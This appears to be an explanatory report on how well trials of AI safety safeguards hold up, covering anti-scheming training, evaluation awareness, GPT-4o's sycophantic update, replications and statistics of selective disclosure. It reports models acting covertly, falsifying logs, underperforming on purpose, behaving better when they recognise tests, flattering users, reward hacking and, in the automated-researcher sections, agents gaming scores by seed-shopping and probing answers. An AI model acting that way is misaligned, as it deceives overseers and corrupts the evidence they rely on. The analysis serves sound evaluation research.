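In September 2025, OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research published a study that faced this problem. A small internal trial of the same kind of training would face it too, although this study was larger and public. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines *scheming* as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another goal. The researchers measured it by counting *covert actions*, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task.

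The researchers trained versions of two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read written principles and reason about them before acting. The principles forbid covert actions and strategic deception, and tell the model to report violations. If the model can't follow them, it should refuse to act and explain the problem to a human. OpenAI hoped that a model taught general principles would behave well for the right reasons, whereas one trained only through punishment might learn to avoid getting caught.

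The researchers then tested the models on 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments in total. One tests whether the model will claim to have finished a programming task that is impossible to complete. Another tests whether it will falsify the log after recording measurements that exceed a required limit. After the training, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, roughly a thirtyfold reduction in both.

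An argument from these figures to safer models in ordinary use has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Covert actions are a good stand-in for scheming.
2. The training made covert actions much rarer in the tests.
3. The tests were different enough from the training that the models couldn't pass by repeating behaviour they had practised.
4. The models didn't behave better merely because they recognised the tests.
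5. So the training also makes scheming much rarer in ordinary use.

Covert actions are a reasonable but imperfect stand-in for scheming. A model can lie about finishing a task without a hidden long-term goal, and a model that schemes skilfully might avoid covert actions whenever it suspects someone is watching. The drop in covert actions is hard to dispute, since it is large and occurred in both models. The researchers also took care to make the tests different from the training. Different people built them, using other methods and targeting other uses of the models.

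The fourth premise is much weaker, as OpenAI acknowledges. The models became more aware of evaluation after the anti-scheming training. To find out whether this affected their behaviour, the researchers edited the models' *chain of thought*, the text a model writes while working out what to do. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed reasoning about being in a test, and rarer when they inserted it. This is good evidence that recognising a test can cause better behaviour, but it doesn't show how much of the thirtyfold reduction came from recognition.

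If o3 recognised the test in 20% of runs before the training and never acted covertly in those runs (both figures are assumptions), it must have acted covertly in about 16% of the remaining runs to produce an overall rate of 13%. If the training had changed only how often the model recognised a test, recognition would have had to rise from 20% to nearly 98% of runs for the overall rate to fall to 0.4%. If recognition rose to 60%, the rate of covert action in the other runs must have fallen from 16% to 1%, which would still be a large real improvement.

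Recognising the tests is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, unless the models recognised nearly all of them without writing that down. Recognition could also explain more than the calculation suggests if most covert actions occurred in a few environments that the models became especially good at recognising.

OpenAI also tested the training on conversations representative of real ChatGPT use, where it reduced deception from 31.4% to 14.2%, a little more than half. OpenAI says this figure isn't directly comparable with the others because the method was different, and that it doesn't fully understand why the reduction was smaller. One possible reason is that the model recognized the artificial tests as tests. Another is that the conversations mostly contain a different kind of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have fixed a user's code. The reduction of about half is the better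 guide to what the training would do for ChatGPT users.

### What later work found about evaluation awareness

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, looked for the origin of this awareness. Schoen works at Apollo and Nitishinskaya at OpenAI, so their study isn't an independent check. They examined a stage of o3's training that was meant to improve its abilities and came before any safety training. During that stage, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. A developer therefore can't assume that a model without safety training is unaware that it is being tested.

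Schoen and Nitishinskaya also studied a broader habit they call *metagaming*, which is reasoning about grading or oversight that isn't part of the scenario. They compared o3 at the end of its ability training with the version that OpenAI released, which had also gone through the usual alignment training (not the experimental anti-scheming training). The results varied a lot between tests:

| Test | Metagaming, before → after | Misaligned actions, before → after |
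|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Underperforming on purpose | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

In the log test, the model may have learned to act honestly for good reasons or to stop writing about the grader. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say that they can't yet tell which. In the test of deliberate underperformance, the rates of underperforming and of thinking about being graded rose together, which is evidence against the assumption that models always behave better when they think about being graded. Awareness of being graded can therefore bias a trial in either direction.

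*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) cites later work in which anti-scheming training only partly stopped models from changing their behaviour under oversight, for example by concealing their intentions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess the alignment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

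*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that behavioural tests are limited in what they can settle. A model might behave differently in tests because it has picked up on a superficial regularity in them, or because it is deliberately pursuing different goals in different settings. Its behaviour in the tests can be identical in both cases, so more runs of the same tests can't separate the two explanations. Evidence from outside the tests, such as the model's reasoning or its behaviour in real use, may help.

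### An update that users liked

Sometimes the tests contain no trick for a model to recognise, but the developer measures the wrong thing. OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, is a well-documented example, although it was a product update rather than a trial of a safety measure. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it had made the model *sycophantic*. As well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

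Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who got the new model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody specifically flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy.

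The testers' subjective impressions gave OpenAI a reason to hold back the update, but it went ahead because users had responded positively. It later said this was the wrong decision. The software developer Simon Willison agreed, writing that the biggest mistake was to give automated evaluations and A/B tests more weight than the testers' judgment.

The A/B test was a particularly poor check on this update. Among other changes, the update rewarded the model during training for answers that got a thumbs-up from users, and the test measured success partly by thumbs-up ratings and by which of two answers users preferred. If people tend to like flattery, the same bias affects both the training and the test, so a good result doesn't show that the training worked as intended. A larger A/B test would have measured users' approval more precisely without revealing the problem. OpenAI said in its first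 statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

OpenAI had also tested several of the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that together they may have caused the problem by weakening the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. A trial that finds no problem with a single change can't rule out problems when that change is combined with others.

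This case doesn't show that developers should always trust expert testers over numbers. OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had felt that something was off about updates that turned out fine. If this happened often, the warning in April was weaker evidence than it now appears. But when testers notice something that the metrics don't cover, good scores do little to answer their concern. OpenAI would have done better to ask the testers for examples, write a short test from them and run it on the old and new models. It has since said that it will add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and will block releases on qualitative evidence even if A/B tests look good.

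### A survey of 16 employees

Anthropic's small survey about Claude Opus 4.6 studied a capability rather than a safeguard, but the company relied on it heavily in a claim about risk. In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic argued that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development, partly because it couldn't fully replace an entry-level researcher at the company. Models had reached the top of the scale on most of the automated tests of this ability, so Anthropic relied mainly on the opinions of 16 staff members.

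The research organisation METR, which reviewed the argument under a nondisclosure agreement, found several problems with the survey. The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools and software around it. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the probability was 1% and one who thought it was 45% would have ticked the same box, so even if all 16 employees had ticked it, Anthropic could not have concluded from that question that the probability was very low.

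The survey's wording also leaned towards ruling the capability out. Its introduction described it as one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached Anthropic's threshold. The table with the key question referred to abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought this might lead employees to understate what the model could do.

Five of the 16 respondents initially gave an answer other than the lowest one. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they had meant and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think that anyone had applied strong pressure. But Anthropic didn't follow up in the same way with the 11 who had given the reassuring answer, so the process could make the survey's results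 more reassuring but not less. Some of those 11 may also have misunderstood the question, or might have changed their minds after a conversation.

Anthropic reported in its summary that no participant believed the model met the threshold. In fact, after follow-up with five participants, 15 put the probability below 50% and one still had not answered the question directly. METR criticised Anthropic in its original review for counting the missing answer as a no. METR dropped the criticism from an updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

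METR considered the small sample only a minor issue. It was more concerned about the coarse scale and about whether employees can accurately judge AI's effect on their work, which it doubted because of its own experiments with software developers. Surveying 1,600 employees wouldn't have fixed either problem. METR also questioned whether Anthropic had chosen the right outcome. A model that ran all the experiments while humans chose the research direction wouldn't have fully automated the work, but it could still greatly accelerate AI progress and create some of the same risks.

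Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. Its reasons included its own tests and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated research in any relevant field. But much of this evidence appeared only after Anthropic had released the model, so it couldn't have supported the original decision. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's next report, notes that Anthropic still rates the risk of automated research by newer models as low, but less confidently, because its best task-based tests have reached their limit.

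### Checks that a small trial can afford

Many of these problems are easier to check for in a small trial than in a large one. With 80 runs, two people can read every transcript instead of relying on an automated judge. They should grade the transcripts in random order, without knowing the condition. Removing the labels may not be enough, because some safeguards leave traces in the transcript. OpenAI's anti-scheming models, for example, quoted the principles they were trained on in their reasoning. The graders can then grade only what the model did and leave its reasoning for a separate analysis. If the developer still wants to use an automated judge, they can use the human grades to estimate the judge's errors separately for each condition, as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend.

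A placebo change helps show whether the content of the safeguard matters. For a safety prompt, the placebo can be a neutral prompt of the same length and format, like those in the medical trial of evidence-sufficiency prompting. For a filter, it can be one that blocks the same share of answers at random. For extra training, it can be a second copy of the model that gets the same amount of training on similar tasks without the safety principles. This would have been useful in the anti-scheming study, because ordinary training can also increase evaluation awareness. However, it requires another training run, while a placebo prompt takes almost no extra work.

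A second outcome measure is most useful if it could fail for different reasons than the main one. Thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side preferences both depend on what users like in the moment, so they would have been a poor pair for detecting sycophancy. OpenAI's test on realistic conversations was a better complement to its artificial scheming tests. A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on safety alone, so the developer should also measure whether the safeguard makes the model less useful, for example by counting how often it refuses harmless requests or abandons a task.

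The developer can start checking for evaluation awareness by searching the transcripts for remarks about tests and comparing how often they occur in each condition. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, calls this *unprompted* awareness. It also measures *prompted* awareness, by asking the model in various ways to distinguish test transcripts from real ones. A model may be able to tell them apart without mentioning it, so a low rate of remarks doesn't rule out awareness.

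Discarding the runs in which the model mentions a test and comparing the rest can create a new bias. If the safeguard makes the model recognise the most obvious traps, discarding those runs leaves the safeguard condition with an easier set of scenarios than the other condition. It is better to keep all the runs and repeat both conditions on tasks that resemble real use as closely as possible. The institute's researchers built such tasks by having a language model summarise transcripts from deployment. If the safeguard reduces harm by a similar amount on these tasks, and the model has trouble distinguishing them from real ones, evaluation awareness becomes a much less likely explanation for the result.

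## Whether the result holds in other models and other hands

Even a trial with plenty of runs, a fair judge and realistic tasks may show only how one model behaved when one team tested it. Someone has to repeat the trial to find out whether the result holds more widely, and different ways of repeating it remove different doubts.

### Four ways to repeat a trial

| Kind | What the second team does | Doubt it removes | Doubt it leaves |
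|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reproduction | Reruns the analysis on the original transcripts | Errors in the code, the counting or the statistics | Luck in the original runs |
| Direct replication | Repeats the trial with the same model, tasks and judge, and collects new runs | Luck | Faults in the design, such as a biased judge |
| Conceptual replication | Tests the same claim with other tasks, another judge or another model | Dependence on one particular design | Whether the safeguard works in the product |
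| Transfer to production | Applies the safeguard to the model and the training system it is meant for | Success only under laboratory conditions | Whether it will work on the next model |

A second person needs to do the reproduction, because whoever wrote the original script may overlook the same bug twice. Since a reproduction reuses the original transcripts, it can't show whether the result was due to chance. If three of the runs with the safeguard were harmful when six would be typical, the reproduction will still find three. New runs would probably correct that, but a judge that mistakes warnings for refusals will make the same error on the new transcripts. Changing the judge and the tasks can reveal this kind of fault, but if the result then disappears, the team may not know which change was responsible.

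A replication's result can differ from the original's even if the original was right. *Replication Studies* (2026) classified 86 replications from outside AI safety and found that 41 were consistent with the original, 30 were partly consistent and 15 were not. Only 12 mainly aimed to check whether a finding was robust. More tried to explain an effect or to test it in a new setting, and a mismatch in a new setting can show the limits of the effect.

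Even a careful trial can produce a result that holds for only one trained model. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce a published machine-learning system. The researchers found a large effect on their own checkpoint (a saved copy of a trained model). They had registered the analysis in advance, collected enough data and controlled for other explanations. The effect disappeared when they changed how they ran that checkpoint, and also when they used a different checkpoint.

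### When outsiders don't have the model

Outsiders can rarely directly replicate a trial conducted inside an AI company. If the safeguard is a prompt or a filter, they need the same version of the model, which the company may have updated or retired. The version available to them may also have filters that the internal one lacked. If the safeguard is a change to training, they need the model's *weights* (the numbers that training adjusts) as well as the company's training data and software.

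Running the old tasks on a newer model is a different test. It may also be unfair if the company has published its scenarios, because the newer model may have seen them in training and recognise them. A developer can avoid most of these problems by keeping a frozen copy of the model and a set of unpublished tasks, but this helps outsiders only if the developer gives them access.

The usual substitute is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and train. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released one that replicates a model with a hidden objective, which four teams had investigated in an earlier Anthropic study. Outsiders can use it to test their own auditing techniques, but they can't check how the original teams did, because those teams audited a different model.

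In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learn *reward hacking*, or cheating on the tasks used to train them, also begin to misbehave in unrelated situations. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this larger study without access to Claude's weights or the details of Anthropic's training. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes how they used four open-weight models and public tools instead.

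Most of the models learned to cheat on programming tasks, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. In one setting, two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, trained with different random seeds, scored 65% and 39% on a test of whether a model will frame a colleague. A team that trained only one copy could have reported either figure as the effect of the training.

Golechha and colleagues also tried *inoculation prompting*, a safety measure from the original study. Researchers tell the model in the training prompt that cheating is acceptable, hoping that it won't generalise from cheating to other bad behaviour. Anthropic had found that this helped. In the open-weight version, misbehaviour was highest with inoculation prompts on two of the tests. This apparent failure to replicate is weak evidence, because there was only one training run for each of six prompts and seeds evidently matter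 a lot. In the discussion under Golechha and colleagues' post, a reader and a respondent agreed that the low rates and wide error bars make it hard to conclude much.

The institute had also replaced the original judges, partly because those judges sometimes scored gibberish or confusion from smaller models as misaligned. So the model, the training and the outcome measure all differed from Anthropic's. Clear success would have been strong evidence that the intervention doesn't depend on Anthropic's private systems, but failure is harder to interpret because any of the changes might explain it.

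### A safety measure in another company's hands

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) says that independent replications are uncommon in AI research and argues that safety claims should remain provisional until other teams have tried to disprove them. That rule is sensible for claims that outsiders are asked to rely on, but a developer can't wait for another team before every internal decision.

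OpenAI supplied one such test in March 2026, *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* Tice and colleagues had proposed training models on fictional documents about AI systems that behave well, so that the models come to expect this of themselves. They did some of this in *midtraining*, a stage between a model's general training on text and its later specialised training. OpenAI's researchers used the same published documents on a model about the size of o4-mini. They trained one version on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI systems, a second on the same number about badly behaved ones, and a third on neither. They then trained all three in reasoning but left out safety training, which could have masked the effect of the documents.

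On Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, the versions ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than in the original work, where models trained on good examples chose the better action about 75% of the time and those trained on bad examples about 60%. In more realistic conversations, the versions trained on good and bad examples mostly had similar scores, which were at or above those of the version trained on neither. On one benchmark, the version trained on bad examples did better than the one trained on good examples. When the models worked as agents, the three versions' average scores didn't differ significantly.

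The replication partly succeeded. The original effect recurred on the original kind of question, in a new model and at another organisation, but it did not extend to realistic behaviour, which is what a developer cares about. OpenAI calls the results preliminary and suggests that more data, different documents or earlier training might work better. Each version also had only one training run, so the small differences between versions may be due to the random seed.

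### A score of 0.97, and then half a point

Anthropic ran into the same difficulty with a method from its own research programme. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for better ways to do *weak-to-strong supervision*, in which a weaker model teaches a stronger one. This setup stands in for a future when people must supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

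The measure was *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student taught by the weak model} - \text{weak model}}{\text{student taught with correct answers} - \text{weak model}}$$

Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the stronger one reaches 80% after training on correct answers and 70% after training on the weak model's answers. The PGR is then 0.5. Because PGR divides by the 20-point gap between 60% and 80%, small errors in accuracy become larger errors in PGR. An error of one point in the 70% figure changes the PGR by 0.05.

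The weak teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen model with 4 billion. They judged which of two chat answers people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing their findings, and reached 0.97 for about $18,000.

The 0.97 is probably somewhat too high. The agents could submit unlimited solutions and see each score, so the test set effectively became a validation set (data for choosing between methods), as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. Some agents tried many random seeds and kept the luckiest. Others worked out correct answers by changing one prediction and checking whether the score rose. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), says that the team detected and disqualified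 such entries. Even without cheating, the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high.

Tests on new data were therefore more informative. The researchers applied two of the agents' methods to judging mathematical answers and computer code, changing only the settings. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on code. The second method relied heavily on what the student model could do without training, and the student was much worse at judging code.

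The researchers then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. According to the technical report, this method had a PGR of 0.78 in the small models, so the test doesn't show how the method that scored 0.97 would perform in production. However, Anthropic's summary calls the tested method the agents' "most effective method", and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the winning method had failed.

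The method that went to production is meant to correct the weak teacher's mistakes. Before training, the researchers' program shows the strong model each pair of answers and records how strongly the model prefers one. In the small-model version, it did this with several prompts and the answers in both orders. The program then estimates where the teacher was probably wrong, adjusts the labels and trains the strong model on them. It makes two rounds of corrections, using the newly trained model's predictions to improve the corrections.

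On Sonnet 4, the best configuration gained 0.5 points, within the noise, on a test of which answers people find helpful. Wen and colleagues found that the model's initial preferences were too weak to correct the labels much. They suspect an *elicitation failure*, meaning that the model could have judged better if asked differently. They had made it choose A or B in a single token, without reasoning first.

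They also offer the less comfortable explanation that the agents' methods tend to exploit features of the models and data used to develop them. The poor result on code supports this, since a method also failed there when the student's initial judgements were weak. But the explanations overlap. If Sonnet 4 makes much better judgements when it can reason first, the feature that the method needs may be present after all. Anthropic could check this before another training run by letting the model reason and seeing whether its preferences agree better with people's. If they do and the method still fails, poor elicitation is no longer a good explanation for the failure.

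The production test changed the model, the data and the training system at once, so it can't separate these explanations. Wen and colleagues also don't give a confidence interval for the 0.5 points. An interval from −0.5 to 1.5 would rule out a large benefit, but one from −5 to 6 would rule out very little. The result is a good reason not to assume that the small-model gains carry over to production, but it is much weaker evidence that they can't.

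### Ten alignment failures

In August 2026, Anthropic published a follow-up with a better design for testing whether methods transfer, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). It covered ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals). For each one, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing ways to train a small open-weight model to reduce the behaviour. Each proposed method was limited to about half an hour of training on one graphics processor.

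The agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks for each behaviour. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the training had covered, then took the geometric mean, which is lower when progress is uneven. A method that covers 80% of the distance on two benchmarks and 5% on a third averages about 32%, compared with an ordinary mean of 55%, and a method with no improvement on one benchmark gets zero.

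They also kept one benchmark for each behaviour hidden from the agents. The highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten behaviours. In a separate comparison, methods developed on only one benchmark didn't generalise. This suggests that anyone planning a small trial should use several different tests while developing a safeguard, not only at the end.

For the remaining tests, Chen and colleagues chose the leading method that did best on the hidden benchmark. When they applied it to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large, the improvement persisted. They also used Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour from a model in simulated conversations. The chosen methods did better than no training for almost every behaviour and conversation length. This was the cleanest of the three tests because nobody had used Petri to choose the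 methods.

The paper reports that the best score for each behaviour was selected from roughly 150 attempts, which biases it upwards. A monitor also flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, and in 26 of those cases an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Human researchers can do the same thing with less obvious intent, by rerunning disappointing trials to check them but not rerunning trials that went well.

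The study strengthens the case that a safety method found on one small model can work on other tests and on somewhat larger models, but it doesn't show that the method would work in production. The largest of the original models had 7 billion parameters, so the enlarged ones had at most about 33 billion. The check for lost abilities was also lenient. A method failed only if the trained model's whole confidence interval on mathematics, general knowledge or instruction-following lay below the original model's, so a real loss could go undetected on a noisy benchmark.

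In a production experiment with a different aim, Claude Sonnet 5 looked for training data to fix all ten problems in an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on a Petri audit. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72%.

These two figures aren't a fair comparison of the training methods, because the agent had optimised its data for the same audit that produced the score, while Anthropic's full training has to cover far more than ten behaviours. The agent also developed its solution on the production checkpoint, so nothing was transferred from a small model. The experiment shows that an agent can quickly improve a production-grade model's audit score with about 2,400 training examples. Chen and colleagues did not test their methods after extensive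 reinforcement learning on other tasks, so it is unknown whether the gain would survive further training.

The study's first version had a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "Reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which fits the evidence better. The new work tests other models and other problems than the April study, but two of its three authors, Wen and Kirchner, worked on both. The code is public, so other teams can at least try it.

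### One company's tests on another's models

The measurements may also depend on who makes them. In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models. This was a trial of evaluations rather than safety measures, but if a company's tests don't work on another company's model, they can't show whether a safeguard works there either.

Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, compared four OpenAI models with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic's tests mostly worked well enough to find problems. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than the Claude models to help with clearly harmful requests, while o3 did as well as the Claude models or better on most tests. Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy. OpenAI (2025) published the results of its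 own tests on Anthropic's models the same day.

The general findings held up better than the specific numbers. Anthropic had built its software for Claude, and the software made the OpenAI models use tools through plain text instead of OpenAI's own mechanism. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with tools in about 6% of all transcripts, often by saying they would use one and then ending their turn. The software also did not preserve the models' hidden reasoning between turns. Claude models succeeded much more often on a test of whether a model could secretly sabotage a task, but Bowman and colleagues attribute most of that difference to how well the models could work with the software.

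"Agentic Misalignment" used a modified blackmail scenario for o3 and o4-mini because the original did not work with them, so their blackmail rates of 9% and 1% are not comparable with those of the other models. A company that borrowed a safeguard along with its tests could easily credit the safeguard with preventing harm when the model had merely failed to operate the tools.

The exercise was less independent than it would have been if the two teams had worked separately, since the companies relaxed some filters for each other and exchanged results before publication. Losing some independence was probably worthwhile, because the cooperation reduced misunderstandings and Bowman and colleagues didn't claim precise comparisons. They suggest that releasing test materials openly would be easier to scale than arranging such exchanges.

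### How large a replication must be

Suppose a trial only just reaches p = 0.05, and the true effect is exactly what the trial estimated. An identical second trial has only about an even chance of reaching p = 0.05 again. The first estimate was 1.96 standard errors from zero, which is the threshold for significance. Estimates from repeat trials would be centred on that same point, so about half of them would fall below the threshold.

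To raise the chance to 80%, the expected result has to be 2.80 standard errors from zero, which is the 1.96 for the threshold plus another 0.84. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size. If the true effect is a fraction $f$ of the original estimate, the replication must be larger than the original by a factor of

$$\frac{n_2}{n_1} = \left(\frac{1.96+0.84}{1.96\,f}\right)^2 \approx \frac{2.04}{f^2}.$$

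With $f=1$, that means about twice as many runs (or trained models, if the safeguard is a training method). But small trials that just reach significance usually exaggerate the effect. If the true effect is half the estimate, the replication needs about eight times as many runs, and an identical trial would succeed only about 16% of the time. A safer approach is to plan the replication to detect the smallest benefit that would justify using the safeguard.

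For the same reason, a replication that misses p = 0.05 doesn't necessarily contradict the original. Suppose harm fell by 20 points in the first trial and by 10 points in the second, with a standard error of 10 points in each. Only the first result is significant, and only just. But the difference between them is 10 points with a standard error of about 14, which chance could easily produce. Comparing the estimates and their intervals is therefore more useful than comparing whether each result reached significance.

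### Combining several small trials

Small trials that are inconclusive separately can be informative together. Suppose three teams each test the same safeguard with 40 runs in each condition. The first gets 3 harmful runs with the safeguard and 8 without, the second gets 5 and 9, and the third gets 4 and 9. None of these differences is statistically significant, so someone who only counted significant results would conclude that the safeguard had failed three times.

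The standard way to pool them is to average the differences $d_i$, giving more weight to precise trials:

$$\hat d = \frac{\sum d_i/s_i^2}{\sum 1/s_i^2}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum 1/s_i^2}},$$

where $s_i$ is the standard error of each trial. The pooled reduction is about 12 percentage points, with a 95% interval from roughly 3 to 21. The size of the benefit is still uncertain, but there is now reasonable evidence that it exists.

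This calculation assumes that all three trials estimate the same effect, but the true effects may differ if the teams used different models. If they vary between models with a standard deviation of 10 points, the interval for the average effect runs from about −3 to 26 points, so it now includes zero. Three trials are too few to estimate that variation well, so whoever pools them should show the result under several assumptions about it. If the safeguard helps one model a lot and harms another, the average is of little use for deciding whether to use it on either.

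Adding up the raw counts from several trials, instead of averaging the trials' differences, can show an effect that none of them found. For example, in a trial on difficult scenarios, 30 of 100 runs with the safeguard might be harmful and 6 of 20 without it, a rate of 30% either way. In another trial, on easy scenarios, the counts might be 1 of 20 with the safeguard and 5 of 100 without it, a rate of 5% either way. The totals are then 31 of 120 with the safeguard and 11 of 120 without it. The safeguard seems to almost triple the rate of harmful runs, only because most of its runs were on the difficult scenarios.

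Pooling also can't remove mistakes that the trials share. If all three teams use the same faulty judge, pooling makes the estimate more precise but leaves the judge's error in it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises this concern about research by AI agents, whose errors may be more alike than those of human researchers because the agents share weights and training data. If the errors of three equally precise trials have a correlation of 0.5, the trials together provide only as much information as one and a half independent trials. A single trial by a team with a different judge, different scenarios and a different base model may then add more information than ten more repeats. All of this assumes that the pool includes the trials that went badly, which nobody outside the company can be sure of.

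## What can be inferred when only some trials are disclosed

If a developer runs eight trials of a safeguard and publishes only the three that went well, the pooled result will overstate the safeguard's effectiveness even though every published number is correct. This is *selective disclosure*, which means choosing which results to publish based on what they were. An outsider who hears of a success therefore needs to know whether the developer would also have reported a failure.

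### One success from one trial, or from five

Suppose again that 20% of safeguards work and that a useless one still passes a trial 5% of the time, but that a trial now has 50% power. A developer runs one trial, having promised to report the result whatever it is, and the result is positive. Of 100 such safeguards, 20 work and 10 of those pass, while 80 don't work and 4 of those pass. The chance that this one works is therefore 10 in 14:

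$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.5}{0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.10}{0.14} \approx 71\%$$

Now suppose the developer runs five independent trials of the same safeguard and announces that a trial succeeded, without mentioning the other four. A safeguard that works will succeed at least once with probability $1 - 0.5^5$, or about 97%. A useless one will do so with probability $1 - 0.95^5$, or about 23%. The chance that the safeguard works is then

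$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.969}{0.2 \times 0.969 + 0.8 \times 0.226} = \frac{0.194}{0.375} \approx 52\%.$$

The developer could use exactly the same words in both cases. With more trials, the announcement is worth even less:

| Trials run | Chance that the safeguard works if at least one trial succeeded |
|---|---|
| 1 | 71% |
| 2 | 66% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 38% |
| 20 | 28% |

The 52% figure averages over different numbers of successful trials, which the developer could easily tell apart. If the developer disclosed that exactly one of the five trials had succeeded, the chance would be 16%, which is lower than before anyone ran a trial. With two successes it would be 78%, and with three it would be 99%. Just over half of these announcements would come from developers with exactly one success, so omitting the count often hides evidence against the safeguard.

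An outsider usually has to guess how many trials were run. If she thinks one trial and five trials are equally likely, her estimate after the announcement should be 57%, which is closer to the 52% for five trials than to the 71% for one. A developer that runs five trials is more likely to have a success to announce, so the announcement is a sign that there were more trials.

The promise to report matters because outsiders can learn from it how many trials there were. If everyone already knows that the developer ran only one, a positive result gives 71% even if the developer would have withheld a negative one.

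All this assumes that the trials tested the same safeguard, that their errors were independent and that the developer would always announce a success. If the five trials use the same judge and it misclassifies warnings as refusals, they can all err in the same way, and a useless safeguard will pass far more than 5% of the time. If the developer tried five different safeguards once each, the one that succeeded still has a 71% chance of working, provided that the others' failures are not evidence about it. So an outsider needs to know how many times the developer tested this safeguard or close variants of it, which may be far fewer than its total number of safeguard trials.

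The number of trials run also matters more when the trials have high power. At 80% power, a success in a single trial gives an 80% chance that the safeguard works, but one or more successes in five trials give only about 52%. At 15% power, roughly that of the invented trial with 40 runs in each group, the two figures are 43% and 38%. The drop is smaller because a single success at low power is weak evidence to begin with.

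### Omissions inside a single trial

A developer can publish every trial and still leave out the failures by reporting only some of the outcomes. Suppose a trial records five kinds of harm, and the safeguard affects none of them. If the five outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one shows a significant improvement is again 23%. Reporting only that outcome is equivalent to running five trials and publishing one. Related outcomes, such as two kinds of deception, tend to rise and fall together, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

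The choice of analysis can have the same effect. In the invented trial with 3 harmful runs against 8, Fisher's two-sided test gives a p-value of 0.19. Comparing the results task by task gives 0.06 if the three tasks that went wrong with the safeguard also went wrong without it. A one-sided version of that comparison, which counts only results in the safeguard's favour, gives 0.03. A statistician could defend any of these, and comparing task by task is the better method here. But a team that tries all three after seeing the data, and reports the last, has had three chances to get a favourable result.

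Reproducing the analysis wouldn't expose selective reporting, because anyone who ran the same test on the same transcripts would also get a p-value of 0.03. Readers could spot a missing trial from a list of the developer's trials, but they would need the original plan to see whether the developer dropped an outcome or changed the analysis.

### Antidepressants in journals and in the regulator's files

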